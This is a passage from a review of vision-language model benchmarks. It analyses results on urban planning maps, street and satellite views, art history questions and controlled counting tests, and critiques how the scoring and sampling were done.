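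The students answered the same number of questions from each task, but the models' 300 questions are spread very unevenly across tasks. If every task counts equally, Qwen3.6-Plus averages 1.717, GPT-5.4 averages 1.512, and Qwen3.6-Flash, the weakest model of the second round, averages 1.365. By this measure, most of the 2026 models scored higher than the students, and the weakest scored about the same.

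This doesn't show that the models are better planners. Forty questions is a small sample, and students are not experienced practitioners. The scoring also favours long answers, because each extra remark may match another scoring point and wrong remarks aren't penalised. A model that writes ten sentences could therefore easily outscore a student who writes two careful ones.

### Is implementation still the main weakness?

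Chen and colleagues conclude that implementation remains the central challenge. That was true of the 2025 models, whose lowest average was for evaluating schemes. The 2026 models scored lowest at recognising map elements, but their three lowest averages are too close for the order to mean much.

Qwen3.6-Flash, a small model that scored only 1.046, also lowers the 2026 average for evaluating schemes considerably. Without it, the average rises to 1.504, above map elements at 1.419 and spatial relationships at 1.441. GPT-5.4 scored 1.586 on evaluating schemes and 1.233 on recognising map elements, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.434 and 1.186.

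Only 29 questions in the benchmark test implementation, all from the Chinese planning exam. The subset of 300 seems to include all 29, because only a weight of about 29 in 300 reproduces the overall scores that Zhu and colleagues published. Only 20 questions test evaluating schemes. If a model's scores on single questions had a standard deviation of 0.5, its average over 20 would have a standard error of about 0.11, more than four times the gap between the averages for map elements and for evaluating schemes.

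The conclusion might still be right about how useful the answers are. Chen and colleagues describe long, unfocused evaluations that don't set priorities and sometimes avoid a judgement. A planner choosing between two sites needs a decision and a reason, but an answer that lists the merits of both may cover most of the scoring points without recommending one or saying why. To measure usefulness, the judge would have to deduct points for irrelevant or wrong statements, or planners would have to say which answers they could use.

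The low scores for map elements are evidence against the idea that models mainly lack planning knowledge. Models with that weakness should read the map correctly and then fail on policy, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 did better on policy than on map elements. However, the Jiangsu example suggests that some policy questions may not require the map. Testing the models without the images would show how many points they can earn from general knowledge of Chinese planning.

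*FRIEDA* (Pyo, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that models have trouble reading maps. The benchmark has 500 questions with short, checkable answers about maps from public reports on city planning, geology, disaster response and other subjects. In one question, the model has to find two regions using the legends of two different maps, work out where they border each other, and read the name of a farm there. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 38.2% of the questions right, and people got 84.9%. Frequent errors included misreading legends and failing to align maps with different scales or styles.

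The human score is somewhat inflated, because Pyo and colleagues removed questions on which fewer than two thirds of the annotators agreed with the reference answer, and most of the annotators had experience with maps. The model's score contrasts with the results on PlanBench-V, where Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 1.472 out of 2, or 74% of the available credit. A single misread symbol can make the whole answer wrong in *FRIEDA* but lose only one scoring point in PlanBench-V.

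### Reference answers drafted by a Qwen model

Qwen2.5-VL 72B drafted the reference answers for PlanBench-V, and planners then reviewed, corrected and rewrote them. This should remove most factual errors, but the final answers may still cover the same points as the drafts, since editors often leave in statements that are correct but unimportant. In the Jiangsu example, the scoring points follow the reference answer almost sentence by sentence. Another Qwen model that tends to mention the same things would then earn points that a different model would miss with an equally good answer.

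Qwen models had the highest scores in both years, as you would expect from this kind of bias. But the model that wrote the drafts did not benefit much. A compressed version of it scored 1.288, below GPT-4o.

Language is another possible reason for Qwen's lead. Most of the maps have Chinese labels, and the two best models at recognising map elements, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6, both come from Chinese companies. Separate scores for the 500 questions about foreign maps would help distinguish the two explanations. If Qwen's lead disappeared on those maps, language would be the more likely cause. If it remained, the drafts could still explain it. Scoring the models against reference answers that planners wrote from scratch would be a more direct test.

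### Resolution and legibility

The maps in the subset range from 352 × 373 to 2,057 × 2,953 pixels. Chen and colleagues tested whether small images lower the scores of Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. For all three, the correlation between the number of pixels and the score on a question was below 0.06 in absolute value. They also sorted the maps into five groups by size and found no significant differences in score. When they averaged the scores for each of the 63 maps, larger maps did slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.22, but this could be due to chance.

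The largest of these maps is small compared with the satellite images in which models miss cars and ships. The image size limits for current Claude models would shrink it to about 78% of its length and width. Chen and colleagues also sharpened unclear maps or looked for better copies, so the models weren't tested on the worst files.

The check makes file size an unlikely explanation for the differences in score, but the models may still have trouble with small print. A large map may contain more labels in smaller type, which would cancel the benefit of its extra pixels. Deng and colleagues avoided this problem in their counting experiment by shrinking the same drone photographs. Shrinking planning maps in the same way would show at what size the models begin to misread the legend.

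### Training a model on planning maps

Zhu and colleagues trained PlanGPT-VL from Qwen2-VL 7B, using about 10,000 questions and answers on 1,000 planning maps. Training raised the model's overall score from 0.910 to 1.566, close to that of Qwen2.5-VL 32B, the larger model that helped write the training answers.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise map elements | 0.902 | 1.417 |
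| Spatial relationships | 0.716 | 1.569 |
| Planning-specific reasoning | 0.943 | 1.729 |
| Link to policy | 0.979 | 1.537 |
| Evaluate a scheme | 0.857 | 1.528 |

The vision encoder stayed unchanged during training, so the improvement in recognising map elements came from better use of information it already supplied. At first sight, this suggests that the low initial scores were due to missing domain knowledge. A model may have to learn what a planning legend looks like and which parts of it matter.

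Training also changed how the model writes. When asked to describe the national key wetlands on a map, the original model answered in one sentence that they were light grey areas in the lower right corner. PlanGPT-VL described their position relative to a river and an expressway, then added that wetlands protect biodiversity, regulate the climate and purify water. These benefits apply to wetlands in general, so anyone could list them without seeing the map. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from longer answers.

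Specialising the model lowered its score on the general exam MMMU from 51.6% to 45.8%. Training on 100 maps did not help, but 500 maps worked as well as 1,000.

### Estimating the make-up of a city

Planners also need numbers, such as how much of a district is green or built over. *USAI-Quant* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can estimate 13 such measures from overhead images of the 335 largest US cities. Each image covers about 450 × 450 metres. The test set has 5,000 images, and each question comes in two versions, one that requires a number and one with four options.

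Some measures require a single area, such as the share of land under buildings. Others combine several areas, such as the ratio of water to vegetation. The most complex is land-use diversity:

diversity = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K) / ln K

K is the number of land uses, and each p is one use's share of the area. If an area is 50% housing, 30% green and 20% commercial, its diversity is 1.03 / 1.10 = 0.94. An even split would give 1, and an area almost entirely of one type would be close to 0.

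For the open questions, a ratio or percentage counts as correct if it is within 0.1 of the true value, so 25% is accepted when the true value is 30%. The number of land uses may be off by one, and diversity by 0.2. The table shows results for InternVL-3, the best general model on most of the multiple-choice questions, and GeoChat, which was trained on satellite and aerial images.

| Measure | InternVL-3, open | GeoChat, open | InternVL-3, four options | GeoChat, four options |
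|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green area | 16.3% | 35.8% | 45.7% | 41.3% |
| Water area | 14.3% | 18.8% | 34.9% | 21.9% |
| Land under buildings | 4.1% | 12.7% | 36.2% | 22.1% |
| Industrial area | 3.9% | 14.3% | 36.5% | 22.9% |
| Water relative to built-up land | 5.8% | 13.2% | 35.6% | 21.6% |
| Number of land uses | 4.1% | 8.7% | 35.1% | 21.6% |
| Land-use diversity | 6.1% | 13.6% | 36.8% | 23.0% |

No model reached 50% accuracy on any measure, even though each question had only four options. The best score, InternVL-3's 45.7%, is 28% after correction for chance, and most of its other corrected scores are about 15%. GeoChat and the two other specialist models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on every measure except green area.

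The scores on the open questions are so low that poor estimates alone may not explain them. A random number between 0 and 1 would be within 0.1 of the truth at least 10% of the time, but InternVL-3 got only 4.1% right for land under buildings. One reason is that it gave a usable number for only about half of those questions. Another could be units, if a model answered "30" and the program required 0.3. It is also not fully clear from the published figures how the scores were calculated. For land-use diversity, the general model LLaVA-1.6 gave a usable number 9.8% of the time and scored 9.7%. Either nearly all its numbers were right, which is hard to believe, or the 9.7% covers only the questions it answered with a number.

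With four answer options, accuracy hardly fell as the measures became more complex, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to. Excluding green area, InternVL-3 averaged 36.3% on measures of a single area, 35.8% on measures that combine several areas, and 36.8% on diversity. If arithmetic were the main obstacle, the single-area measures should have been much easier. The models seem to go wrong earlier, when they identify the land uses or estimate their size.

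### Words in the prompt and errors in the map data

Wang and colleagues also conclude that the models rely heavily on keywords in the prompt, because on the open questions they scored best for green area and water area, which the prompts call "green" and "urban blue" area. They suggest that these colour words and "percentage" have a clear meaning for the models.

The results don't fully support this. With four options, InternVL-3 scored lower on water area than on any of the other 12 measures. Vegetation is also easy to see from above, which would explain the high scores for green area even if the word had no effect. Many city images probably contain no water, so a model that answers "zero" would often be right.

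In a separate test, Wang and colleagues put the same questions to Qwen3-VL 8B in ten different wordings, and accuracy barely changed. But all ten wordings kept the name of the measure, such as "green area percentage", and changed only the sentence around it, so the test can't show whether the name matters. Replacing that name with "share of the ground covered by plants" would be more informative, as would asking the questions without the images.

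The reference values are another source of error. They come from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain, and models tended to be less accurate in cities where its data were poorer. OpenStreetMap also records how land is used, which can differ from what is visible. A suburb's trees and lawns may be in an area classed as residential, so a model that correctly identifies a lot of greenery could get a low score. From above, even a planner might not be able to tell an office block from a block of flats. The benchmark has no human scores for comparison, so it is hard to know how much of the shortfall is due to the models.

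The main comparison covers seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL-3 did little better, but Wang and colleagues did not test the leading proprietary models.

### Street photographs and overhead views

To match a street photograph with a satellite image, a person has to imagine the street from above. Because the buildings and roads are large and the task requires no professional training, it is a fairly direct test of whether a model can combine evidence from different places.

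*UrBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, tested 21 models on 14 urban tasks. The models did worst on questions that combined street and satellite views, averaging 36.2%, compared with 42.3% on satellite views alone and 54.6% on street views alone.

| Task | People | GPT-4o | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the matching image from the other view | 92.6% | 85.9% | 23.9% |
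| Find where the camera stood | 82.9% | 35.3% | 25.1% |
| Find which way the camera pointed | 85.7% | 30.7% | 23.2% |
| Name the city | 30.0% | 79.2% | 24.8% |

GPT-4o could usually tell that two images showed the same place, but it could barely work out where in the satellite image the photographer was standing. It knew far more about cities than the people it was compared with, so the problem in these tasks was geometry rather than a lack of knowledge.

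Newer models have improved at identifying which way a camera was pointing. In the test from *m2sv* (Shin, Buriek and Molybog, 2026), the model receives a photograph taken at a road junction and a map of the junction with two to seven labelled directions, and has to choose the one the camera faced.

| Reader | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.2% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 57.2% | 38% |
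| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.2% | 49% |
| Eight annotators, average | 72.0% | 59% |
| Expert | 95.0% | 93% |

Gemini 3 Pro came within seven points of the average annotator, but the expert, who had helped create the dataset, scored far higher than both. The annotators' average excludes two people whose answers hardly agreed with anyone else's. One of them consistently chose the opposite direction because they had misunderstood the marker on the map, which is an error in following the instructions rather than in spatial reasoning.

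The shape of the junction affected the models more than the number of options. After correction for chance, they did best with three directions and worse with two or four. Many three-way junctions are T-shaped, so the layout rules out some answers. A straight road or a regular crossroads looks much the same from opposite directions. There, the model has to use landmarks, such as a park on the left and a tower on the right. Shin and colleagues found that the best open model they had trained sometimes confused the viewer's left and right with directions on the map.

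Training on such questions raised Qwen3-VL 8B's score from 34.3% to 43.9%, but did not reliably improve its results on other spatial tests. *CityCube* (2026) also found that training helped on questions about cities seen from several viewpoints. Small models trained for the task scored above 60%, while large general models scored at most about 54%, 34 points below people.

Other cross-view tasks remain much harder. *CVSBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a box around an object in one view and asked for a box around the same object in the other. GPT-5-chat's boxes overlapped the correct ones by 12% on average, compared with 94% for people. When the model chose which of four street photographs matched an arrow on a satellite image, it got 31.7% right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while people got 98.3%.

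The benchmark's ordinary questions test less directly whether a model can combine views, because it receives only one of the two images. It might have to infer the shape of a roof from a street-level photograph. Sometimes the photograph may not contain the answer, although people still got more than 85% of these questions right.

Liu and colleagues tried two ways of helping Qwen3-VL 4B with such questions. Training it to reason in words about the missing view raised accuracy by less than two points on average. Giving it an artificial three-dimensional picture of the scene, made by a Google image generator from the same photograph, raised accuracy by 3.3 points. For roofs, accuracy rose from 9.9% to 18.7%. The picture contained no new observations of the place, so it may have helped by changing the viewpoint for the model. But the generator could also have contributed its own knowledge of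 what roofs usually look like.

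## Identifying and interpreting works of art

Understanding art involves several tasks, and they differ in how far anyone can check the answer.

| Task | Example | Can the answer be checked? |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Is this a woodcut or an etching? | Yes, from museum records or the object itself |
| Subjects and symbols (iconography) | Which saint is this? | Mostly, because artists followed known conventions |
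| Attribution | Who painted this? | Often, from documents and laboratory tests |
| Style | Is this Baroque or Rococo? | Partly, because the boundaries are conventions |
| Composition | How does the layout draw attention to one figure? | The layout yes, its effect only partly |
| Quality | Is this a good painting? | No |

Even attribution can stay wrong for years. *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) describes how a leading Vermeer expert praised a forgery by Han van Meegeren, who did not confess until 1945.

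### School exams

*EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) uses school questions because teachers and exam boards have already agreed on the answers. Of the 871 questions, 668 come from Italian exercises on Renaissance painting and 203 from the American Advanced Placement (AP) exam in art history. Half include an image. The questions come in seven formats, from multiple choice to finding the wrong words in a text.

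| Model | Multiple choice, one answer | Average of seven formats |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.5% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.7% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.1% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.6% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 88.6% | 64.5% |

The best of the 12 models scored near the maximum on multiple choice, but other formats were much harder for some of them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.9% when it had to fill in blanks without a list of words, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 6.2% at finding wrong words, compared with 78.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Spinaci and colleagues conclude that knowing art history and being able to use that knowledge are separate abilities.

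Part of the difference may come from how the models format their answers. When models had to fill blanks from a word list, also requiring a short justification changed their scores by −35 to +41 points, depending on the model. One extra instruction is unlikely to change what a model knows by that much.

Images made the questions slightly harder. After controlling for format, language and model, the odds of a correct answer were 0.77 times as high when a question had an image. A model that gets 90% of the text-only questions right would therefore get about 87% of the questions with images right. The odds were also about half as high for Italian questions as for English ones. Language may be the reason, but the training data is also more likely to include the AP papers, which are public, than the Italian exercises, which require a login. Spinaci and colleagues report no student scores for comparison.

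### Naming a style

In *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose among five styles, so guessing would score 20%. The paintings and their labels come from WikiArt, an online collection.

| Styles | GPT-5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Early modern, such as Baroque and Rococo | 69% | 71% |
| Modern, such as Cubism and Fauvism | 74% | 73% |
| Architecture, such as Gothic and Romanesque | 88% | 84% |
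| Five very different styles of art | 90% | 93% |

Six art historians then named the styles of 50 works, ten from each of five styles. Their average agreement with WikiArt was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Since chance agreement was 20%, this corresponds to agreement on 64% of the works (0.20 + 0.55 × 0.80). The researchers had chosen the sample so that the model was right on 70%.

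The model matched WikiArt's style labels slightly more often than the average art historian did. That doesn't make it a better judge of style, since it may have learned WikiArt's labeling conventions from the web. The historians agreed only moderately with one another (kappa of 0.52), so a score of 95% on closely related styles would probably reflect knowledge of those conventions more than skill at recognizing style.

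Limpijankit and colleagues also tested which parts of a picture the model's answer depended on. They cut each picture into 16 patches and searched the model's internal representations for recurring patterns, such as black-and-white cross-hatching. Blurring the four patches most closely tied to the correct style lowered the probability of that answer more than blurring four random patches did. The model therefore uses visible features, although the same patches might also help it recognise a famous picture.

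Some of the features were odd. For example, the model strongly associated trees and forests with Romanticism, a link the historians did not make when they saw the pattern on its own. They thought the model sometimes relied too much on what a picture shows and too little on how the artist made it.

### Recognising saints

Painters identified saints by standard attributes, such as the arrows of Saint Sebastian. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language and Multimodal Large Language Models*, Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2025) asked models to choose among ten figures from Christian art. The table includes SigLIP, which is a simpler model that measures how well a caption fits an image, and a conventional image classifier trained on each collection.

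| Collection | Images | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | SigLIP | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtDL | 1,864 | 90.5% | 86.0% | 53.9% | 84.4% |
| ICONCLASS | 863 | 83.3% | 75.3% | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Wikidata | 718 | 45.9% | 45.8% | 66.3% | 44.0% |

Adding a description of each saint's attributes to the prompt raised SigLIP's score on ArtDL to 70.6% but left Gemini's unchanged at 90.2%. Gemini could evidently already interpret the symbols. There is no human score for comparison.

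The low scores on Wikidata are harder to explain. Spinaci and colleagues suspect that the large models had seen ArtDL and ICONCLASS during training. They also found 36 pairs of images showing the same painting in two collections. Gemini gave the same answer for both images in only 12 pairs. In one pair, it identified Saint Jerome in the ArtDL image but chose Saint Catherine for the Wikidata image.

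A model that remembers a painting, or can read its symbols, should usually do well with either copy. The difference could come from memory of the exact file or from a technical problem. Gemini and GPT-4o scored almost the same on Wikidata, 20 points below a much simpler model, which would be unlikely if the cause were a lack of knowledge. The Wikidata images kept their original, varying sizes. GPT-4o also received images in batches of five, so some of its answers may have been matched to the wrong image. Rerunning the pairs one image at a time, at a fixed size, would test these explanations.

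### Naming the artist

Fu and colleagues tested attribution on 39,530 WikiArt paintings by 128 artists. They asked six models two yes-or-no questions about each painting: whether it was a real painting from the correct artist, and whether it was one from a random other artist. They corrected the scores for chance.

Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.2 11B did best, with corrected scores above 40% on both questions, which means they answered at least 70% correctly. GPT-4.1 mini tended to reject every artist, and Pixtral 12B tended to accept whichever artist the question named.

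The models did not seem to do better with famous artists or works. Van Gogh and Dalí were among the ten artists with the lowest scores, and all six models answered that the *Mona Lisa* was not a real Leonardo. These results may mean that models don't rely on remembering famous works, but the wording of the question could also explain them. A model may recognise the *Mona Lisa* and still answer "no" because the web is full of copies and parodies, or because the image file is only a reproduction.

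The scores on AI-generated imitations support this explanation. M. C. Escher had the lowest score of all for his real works, close to zero, and the highest for imitations made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, for which "no" was always correct. A model that always answers "no" would get exactly this pattern:

- **Real works:** −100% on the question about the correct artist and +100% on the question about another artist, for an average of 0%.
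- **Imitations:** +100% on both questions.

Leonardo, Michelangelo and Dalí also ranked low for their real works and near the top for the Stable Diffusion imitations. The models seem to have tended to reject famous names, whether or not they recognised the pictures. Asking "Who painted this?" would avoid this problem. Five of the six models are small and open, so the results are weak evidence of how well the leading models of 2026 attribute art.

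### Chinese art from the Palace Museum

*CArtBench* (2026) covers paintings, calligraphy, sculpture, ceramics and stationery from the Palace Museum in Beijing. Its main part has 14,421 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions about 1,589 works. GPT-5.2 generated the questions from the museum's catalogue, and an art expert who checked 1,000 of them found one error.

Qwen3-VL 235B answered 84% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 mini 79%, but on one of the six question types they scored only 56% and 46%. The paper describes this type as inferring a period from a style, although the order of its list suggests it was about symbols. Either task would require specialist knowledge.

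Qwen's advantage was largest on the same type, at ten points. More training on Chinese material could explain it, but so could model size, since GPT-5 mini is a smaller version of GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 48% overall. In a separate writing task, it included all the required headings in 26% of its essays, while every other model did so in at least 98%. Part of its low score may therefore come from not following the format.

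Another part of *CArtBench* tests whether models can tell an authentic work from a similar imitation. The best models got 6 of 10 pairs right. Random guessing would do at least that well 38% of the time, while a connoisseur who is right 90% of the time would score 6 or lower only about 1% of the time. Ten pairs are therefore too few to rank the models, but enough to make expert-level skill unlikely. Experts who reviewed the errors said the models gave too much weight to seals and inscriptions and too little to the consistency of the brushwork.

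There is little evidence on how well models analyse composition. *CArtBench* has a question type for "composition or format", apparently the one on which Qwen3-VL scored 88%. But this type also covers format, and recognising a hanging scroll is much easier than explaining how a painter arranged the figures on it.

### Known and unknown painters

A model that recognises a painting can recall its date, style and meaning from text without examining the picture closely. To separate memory from perception, researchers can compare the model's performance on famous works and on obscure ones of similar difficulty, or withhold the title, which often gives away the subject. They can also alter a famous picture, for instance by replacing a saint's arrows with a book. A model that relies on memory may still describe the arrows.

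In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared painters that a model could name with painters it could not. They first asked each model who had created each work and sorted the works by its answers. They then showed the model one painting and four others, and asked which of the four had the same style. The correct answer was the one by the same painter, so random guessing would score 25%.

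| Model | Known, direct answer | Unknown, direct answer | Known, with reasoning | Unknown, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 65.4% | 48.6% | 59.4% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 72.0% | 47.8% | 73.0% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.6% | 36.0% | 37.8% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.0% | 39.2% | 56.0% | 40.6% |

Three of the four models did much better with painters they could name. Step-by-step reasoning widened the gap for Qwen3-VL 8B, because it lowered accuracy on unknown painters by more than ten points. Shahgir and colleagues suggest that the model identifies both painters and compares the names instead of the pictures. Without a name, it has to put the style into words, and a poor description can mislead it. A related experiment supports this, as models got better at matching meaningless squiggles after the researchers taught them invented names for the shapes.

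But the painters that a model can name may also have more distinctive styles. When Shahgir and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL 8B's internal representations of the paintings, without asking it for an answer, known works still had a 17-point advantage. Either their styles are easier to tell apart, or recognition has already changed how the model represents them. The models also scored well above chance on unknown painters, so they can match styles to some extent without knowing the painter's name.

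Older evidence suggests that models could not identify most individual works. In *Towards Artwork Explanation in Large-scale Vision Language Models* (2024), GPT-4-Vision gave the exact title for only 9% of 963 artworks, and it did better on famous ones. It may have identified the painter or subject of many others, and newer models can probably name more works.

*Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models* (2025) tested how three models interpreted the emotions in 38 works whose titles were withheld, with experts judging the results. The models described the content well, and often the emotions too, largely regardless of period or style. They failed on complex symbolist paintings and on works where the artist broke with convention or used symbols ambiguously. This is consistent with the models having learned common visual conventions rather than remembering individual works.

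### Reproductions and commentary on the web

Art can be an easy domain for models that have already learned the specialist knowledge it requires. Museums, encyclopedias and shops publish reproductions with captions that name the artist, date and style, and the best-known works have extensive commentary. Hospital scans rarely appear online with comparable explanations. This would explain why models came within a point of lay annotators on paintings in *HRScene* but scored close to chance on lung tissue.

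Several results fit this account. Models did better with painters they could name, and Gemini gained nothing from a description of the saints' attributes. In *CArtBench*, every model scored lower on ceramics and stationery than on paintings, which may have attracted more commentary. The low scores for Van Gogh and Dalí seem to contradict the account, but they probably reflect the wording of the question.

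Having many examples online isn't enough for models to do well. Sheet music is also plentiful, but models did badly on it in MMMU-Pro, perhaps because captions seldom list the notes. All this evidence is indirect, since none of these experiments measured how often a work appeared in the training data. A better test would compare accuracy on each painting with the number of captioned copies of it.

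The choice of test images may also make the models seem more capable than they are. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) found that WikiArt consists mainly of Western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Models could do much worse on art that few people have photographed and described.

### Disagreement about meaning and quality

Experts often disagree about interpretation, so a perfect score may not be realistic. For *MuseBench* (2026), a test of the audiovisual arts, two experts in each field answered 320 questions without seeing the answer key and scored 86.6% and 84.4%. A third expert reviewed the disagreements, upholding the key on 303 questions and changing it on 17. Most of the experts' wrong answers were therefore judged to be their own mistakes, so a model could legitimately score higher than they did. But given the 17 changes, differences of a few points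 between models may come from errors in the key.

Written interpretations are harder to score. *CArtBench* asked for essays on 86 works and measured how closely they matched an expert's text. One measure, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of characters that two texts share in the same order. Human writers scored 0.70 and the best model 0.24. The human score is surprisingly high for essays written independently. The writers may have drawn on the same standard accounts as the expert, in which case the gap could partly reflect familiarity with conventional wording.

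Critiques have much less in common when critics write freely. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), three people's critiques of the same photograph had an average score of 0.14 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording, although scores in different languages are only roughly comparable. On another measure, the critiques of 8% of the photographs were less alike than unrelated texts, because competent critics often discussed entirely different things. On a measure of similarity in meaning, every model matched the human critiques better than the critics matched one another. A general text that touches on every common topic would also score well on this measure, so the result doesn't show that the models are better critics.

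Asking people to rate the texts avoids comparing wording, but raters also disagree. *ArtSeek* (2025) asked an art historian and two lay people to score descriptions of paintings, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.65. An LLM judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with those of the human raters. The judge agreed most closely with a lay person, so this is weak evidence that it can judge expertise.

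Judgements of quality vary even more. For *Multimodal LLMs Can Reason about Aesthetics in Zero-Shot* (2025), 18 people with knowledge of fine art made 80,000 comparisons between images. A single ranking explained these choices with a score of 0.17, on a scale where 0 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. If every comparison were equally clear, the ranking would predict about 74% of the choices. The score rose to 0.31, or about 82% of the choices, only after the researchers removed about a third of the judgements as uncertain or inconsistent. A model's score on the remaining comparisons measures how well it predicts the clearer preferences and leaves out many of the cases on which people disagree.

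*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that people's preferences were easier to predict for representational art than for abstract art, where responses were more personal. An automatic scorer can apply one such preference as a general standard. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* found that the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that rates how attractive an image is, gave high ratings to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of French street scenes, and lower ratings to works by Picasso, Warhol and Dalí.

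## Controlled tests of counting, small objects and global reasoning

Comparisons between domains mix several factors, such as the task and the number and size of objects. In a controlled test, researchers vary one factor and keep the rest the same. They can also rule out missing domain knowledge as the cause of errors by using coloured shapes, dots or everyday objects.

### Counting coloured shapes

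*[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, the newest from 2025, on images of one to nine shapes on a black background. Each shape had its own cell in a 9 × 9 grid, so none hid another. A typical question was how many magenta circles there were, followed by the possible answers. All 24 combinations of four shapes and six colours appeared in the same positions. Each model answered 17,496 questions.

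Guessing would score 11%. The best model, Google's PaliGemma 2, got 75% right, Qwen2-VL 65% and InternVL3 52%. Averaged over all seven models, accuracy was 58% for circles and 47% for squares, but it varied by less than three points between colours. Counting the objects one by one should work equally well for both shapes, so the models probably did something else.

Alghisi and colleagues then added other shapes to the pictures of large magenta circles.

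| Added shapes | In common with the target | Average accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small red stars | Nothing | 45.2% | −14.0 |
| Large red stars | Size | 43.4% | −15.9 |
| Large magenta stars | Size and colour | 40.0% | −19.3 |
| Large red circles | Size and shape | 36.1% | −23.1 |

Adding one shape lowered accuracy by 14 points on average, and adding nine lowered it by 21. Qwen2-VL lost 28 points with one added shape and about the same with five or nine, but InternVL3 did better with most kinds of added shape. Aerial photographs of car parks usually contain vans and lorries too, so some of the difficulty of counting cars from above may come from the other vehicles rather than the cars' size.

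Spreading the objects out had no consistent effect. Five of the seven models did better when the shapes were close together, by up to 13 points, but PaliGemma 2 did 18 points better when they were far apart. The models averaged 59% on clustered shapes and 57% on scattered ones. Alghisi and colleagues suggest that models struggle to combine information from several parts of an image. That may be true of InternVL3, which did 12 points worse when the shapes were scattered, but these results don't support it as a general rule.

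### Retraining the output layer

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, each of which updates the lists of numbers that represent them. An output layer then turns the last list into a probability for every possible next token, including the digits. To find out where the count goes wrong, Alghisi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the number of objects from the model's internal numbers at each stage. If the classifier succeeds at a given stage, the internal numbers there must contain information about how many objects there are.

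The vision encoder's output already contained enough information to solve the task. The classifier was almost perfect after the last layer, yet LLaVA-OneVision's own answers were about 30 points less accurate. Alghisi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the other models they analysed and concluded that the output layer was the main source of errors. They then retrained only that layer, once on pictures of other shapes and once on 3,000 photographs.

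| Model | Shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 74.9% → 89.3% | 66.7% → 74.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.5% → 81.1% | 46.1% → 49.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.7% → 80.1% | 62.6% → 65.6% |
| InternVL3 | 52.3% → 73.5% | 67.1% → 70.5% |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 45.7% → 66.6% | 46.3% → 51.0% |

Retraining the output layer raised scores by an average of 17 points on shapes and 4.5 on photographs. The models still got 22% wrong on shapes, whereas retraining should have brought their scores close to 100% if the output layer were the only fault. In photographs, where objects overlap and vary in appearance, most of the errors seem to have causes other than the output layer. The classifier's task may also have been easier than it seems. Every arrangement appeared in 24 versions that differed only in the kind of object, so unless the researchers kept all 24 in either the training set or the test set,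 the classifier had already seen many of the test arrangements in another colour.

### Pointing at each object before counting

A model can give the right number without having found the objects, as Owusu and Sheshappanavar (2026) point out in *Object Counting Across Modalities*, a survey of counting methods. One remedy is to make the model locate each object before it gives a total. In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) trained four models on pictures with one to nine shapes and tested them on pictures with 10 to 18. They trained one version of each model to give only the number and another to write the coordinates of every object first.

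| Model | Untrained, number only | Untrained, points first | Trained, number only | Trained, points first | Program counts the trained model's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 20.7% | 3.0% | 30.9% | 19.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 23.4% | 14.0% | 32.0% | 46.2% | 95.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 19.2% | 9.3% | 30.2% | 72.2% | 92.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 46.8% | 24.4% | 45.5% | 97.3% | 97.9% |

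Pointing made the untrained models worse. After training, it greatly helped three of the four models, and counting the points with a program worked best for all four. Qwen2.5-VL 3B listed the right number of points 80% of the time but gave the right total only 19% of the time. It had learned to find the objects but couldn't count the points it listed once there were more than nine.

When the researchers replaced the coordinates with meaningless tokens, no model did as well on the larger numbers, so the gain depends on the positions and not just on writing one item per object. On photographs with up to ten objects, pointing improved results by up to 12 points over training on the number alone.

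*Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on newer models without training them. A model could place numbered tags on the image, look at the result, and add more tags before answering. To measure counting without tags, the researchers showed each model black dots on a white background and recorded the largest number of dots up to which it was exactly right at least 80% of the time. The table also shows accuracy on photographs, first without and then with tags.

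| Model | Dots counted reliably | 2–10 objects in a photograph | 8–80 objects in a photograph | Typical tag error, share of image side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
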